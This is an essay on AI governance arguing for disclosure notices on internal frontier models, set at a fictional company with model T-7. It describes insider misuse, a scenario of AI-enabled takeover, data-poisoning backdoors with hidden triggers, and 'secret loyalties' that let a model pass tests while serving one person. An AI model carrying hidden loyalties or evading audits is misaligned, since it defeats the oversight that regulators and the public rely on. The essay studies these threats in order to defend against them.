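Twelve safety testers at Tarrowby have a version of T-7 that does not refuse harmful requests. Suppose one of them uses it to break into a bank. The regulator would already know from the notice that this version existed and how many people could use it, and might have asked who was watching the testers. After the break-in, investigators would have a short list of suspects. But the notice would not show what the tester was doing that week, so the company could catch the misuse in time only through its session logs and monitors.

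An employee with deeper access could change the model itself. The Apollo primer notes that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. People outside the company noticed because they could use Grok. In an internal model, an instruction to favor one employee's interests might last much longer.

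Davidson and colleagues recommend taking a hash of a model's weights as soon as training ends and storing copies in several safe places. A company could include that hash in its notice, along with one for the standing instructions, so that later tampering would show. But Tarrowby would need a new hash for every legitimate update, and the method can't detect tampering before the first hash.

### A chief executive who signs a misleading notice

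Suppose Tarrowby's chief executive has a private copy of T-7 with no logging and no refusals, and uses it to collect damaging information about politicians who want to regulate the company. The notice lists twelve people with an unrestricted version but omits the chief executive, who is the thirteenth.

The notice tells the regulator nothing about the private copy, and may make the regulator less suspicious. But the notice's figure of twelve is now a specific false claim, signed and dated. The safety officer who countersigned it or an auditor with the access records can recognize it as false, and so can the engineer who set up the thirteenth account, if the company shows staff the relevant entry. Without the notice, the engineer would know only that the boss had an unusual account, which may not be against any rule.

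Updates would matter as much as the first filing. Apollo and Davidson et al. both describe people who begin with modest aims, and someone who drifts into wrongdoing may never consciously decide to do it. The 90-day review would force a decision, because the executive would have to disclose the account, close it or lie. Some people would stop at that point, though surely not all.

This protection weakens as AI replaces employees. If AI systems that answer only to the chief executive set up the account, run the tests and draft the notice, there might be no human witness. Records of computing power might not help either if the plan relies mainly on software improvements. A notice should therefore state which parts of the development process people still control. Davidson and colleagues want separate human teams to control different stages even after AI can do the work. A company that stopped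 doing this would have to say so in its notice.

### A company and its officials together

If the officials who receive a notice are part of the scheme, they learn nothing new from it. They can also use it as cover, since the company has complied with the law. If a president wanted to use a company's model against political opponents, both the president and the company could describe the work in writing as cyber defense.

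Only someone who read the notices and was not part of the scheme could interfere with it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about models' capabilities and uses with legislators from all major parties, executive officials and independent experts. The cleared body would provide such a reader if the president could not remove its members. They would see that T-7 had a new government user, and could ask what the work was and, if it was a covert operation, whether it had its own finding.

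An obvious way for conspirators to avoid scrutiny would be to take the model out of the notice system. The Defense Department runs its most sensitive work as Special Access Programs. Patell and Guest explain that the defense secretary may leave information about "waived" programs out of the usual reports and share it only with the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each defense and intelligence committee. They suggest barring waived status for weapons derived from AI. A law on notices should also require a company to keep filing when the government becomes the model's main user.

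A government could go further and build its own model, as in one scenario from Davidson and colleagues. In 2030 the United States merges frontier development into a single project, whose director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems loyal to him and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. A law that applied only to private developers would not cover that project. Deeks's proposal for a presidential determination comes closer to covering it, but relies on the president being honest and well informed.

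### Aims hidden in the model

In all four cases, the person signing might know less about the model than they think. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how an attacker could add hidden behavior by slipping text into the training data. A simple backdoor makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. To avoid discovery, an attacker could require two triggers at once, including the name of a target company that would never come up in the developer's tests. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of widely different sizes.

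A secret loyalty needs no trigger, since the model would look for chances to help its master in whatever work it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to soon. If T-7 had such a loyalty, Tarrowby's chief executive could still sign a notice in which every line was true, because the model would have behaved well during its tests and passed them.

Finding hidden aims requires access to the training data and the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tight control over access to the training systems, audits of the data, examination of the model's behavior and weights, and monitoring of the model in use in case the other measures fail. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped. Davidson and colleagues add that auditors may fail if the company's AI is much better than their own. A notice can't fix these weaknesses, but it could list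 which of these checks the company had carried out and who did them, which would be useful even if the company had done none.

### False assurance

The best argument against notices is that they would reassure officials without reducing the risk much. Suppose that one chief executive in a hundred means to misuse a model, and that all the honest ones and nine in ten of the others file reassuring notices. A regulator who reads such a notice should lower their estimate of the chance that its signer is dishonest from 1% to about 0.9% (0.009 ÷ 0.999). An overworked regulator might treat the notice as much stronger evidence of honesty than that, and spend the week on another company.

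Congress's experience with Angola supports both sides of this argument. President Ford signed a finding in July 1975, and six committees were entitled to briefings, so on paper Congress knew about the operation. But a former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled, "We were 'established eunuchs.'" He said that such briefings were often cursory and that the few people who heard them could not tell their colleagues.

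But Senator Dick Clark, who had been briefed, traveled to Africa that August and learned that South Africa was supporting one of the same factions. He became concerned that the United States had aligned itself with the apartheid government. In November the CIA's director, who had publicly denied that the United States was supplying weapons directly, admitted in a closed hearing that it was providing arms. The testimony leaked the next day, and Clark began to wonder whether the agency was more directly involved than he had been led to believe. Congress then cut off the money. A few years later the Senate intelligence committee drafted a report accusing the CIA of "misinforming and misleading the Congress". Although the briefing was inadequate, Clark learned from it that there was something to look into, and he could compare the CIA's account with what he found.

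A notice would give whistleblowers and auditors the same kind of baseline, provided the regulator treated it as a list of claims to check. Suppose a notice contains 12 entries that an auditor could verify, one of them is false, and the auditor checks three at random each quarter. The chance of checking the false one is 25% in any quarter and about 68% over a year (1 − 0.75⁴). This assumes the auditor would recognize a false entry on checking it, which is realistic for an entry stating how many people have access, but much less so for a claim that the model has no hidden aims.
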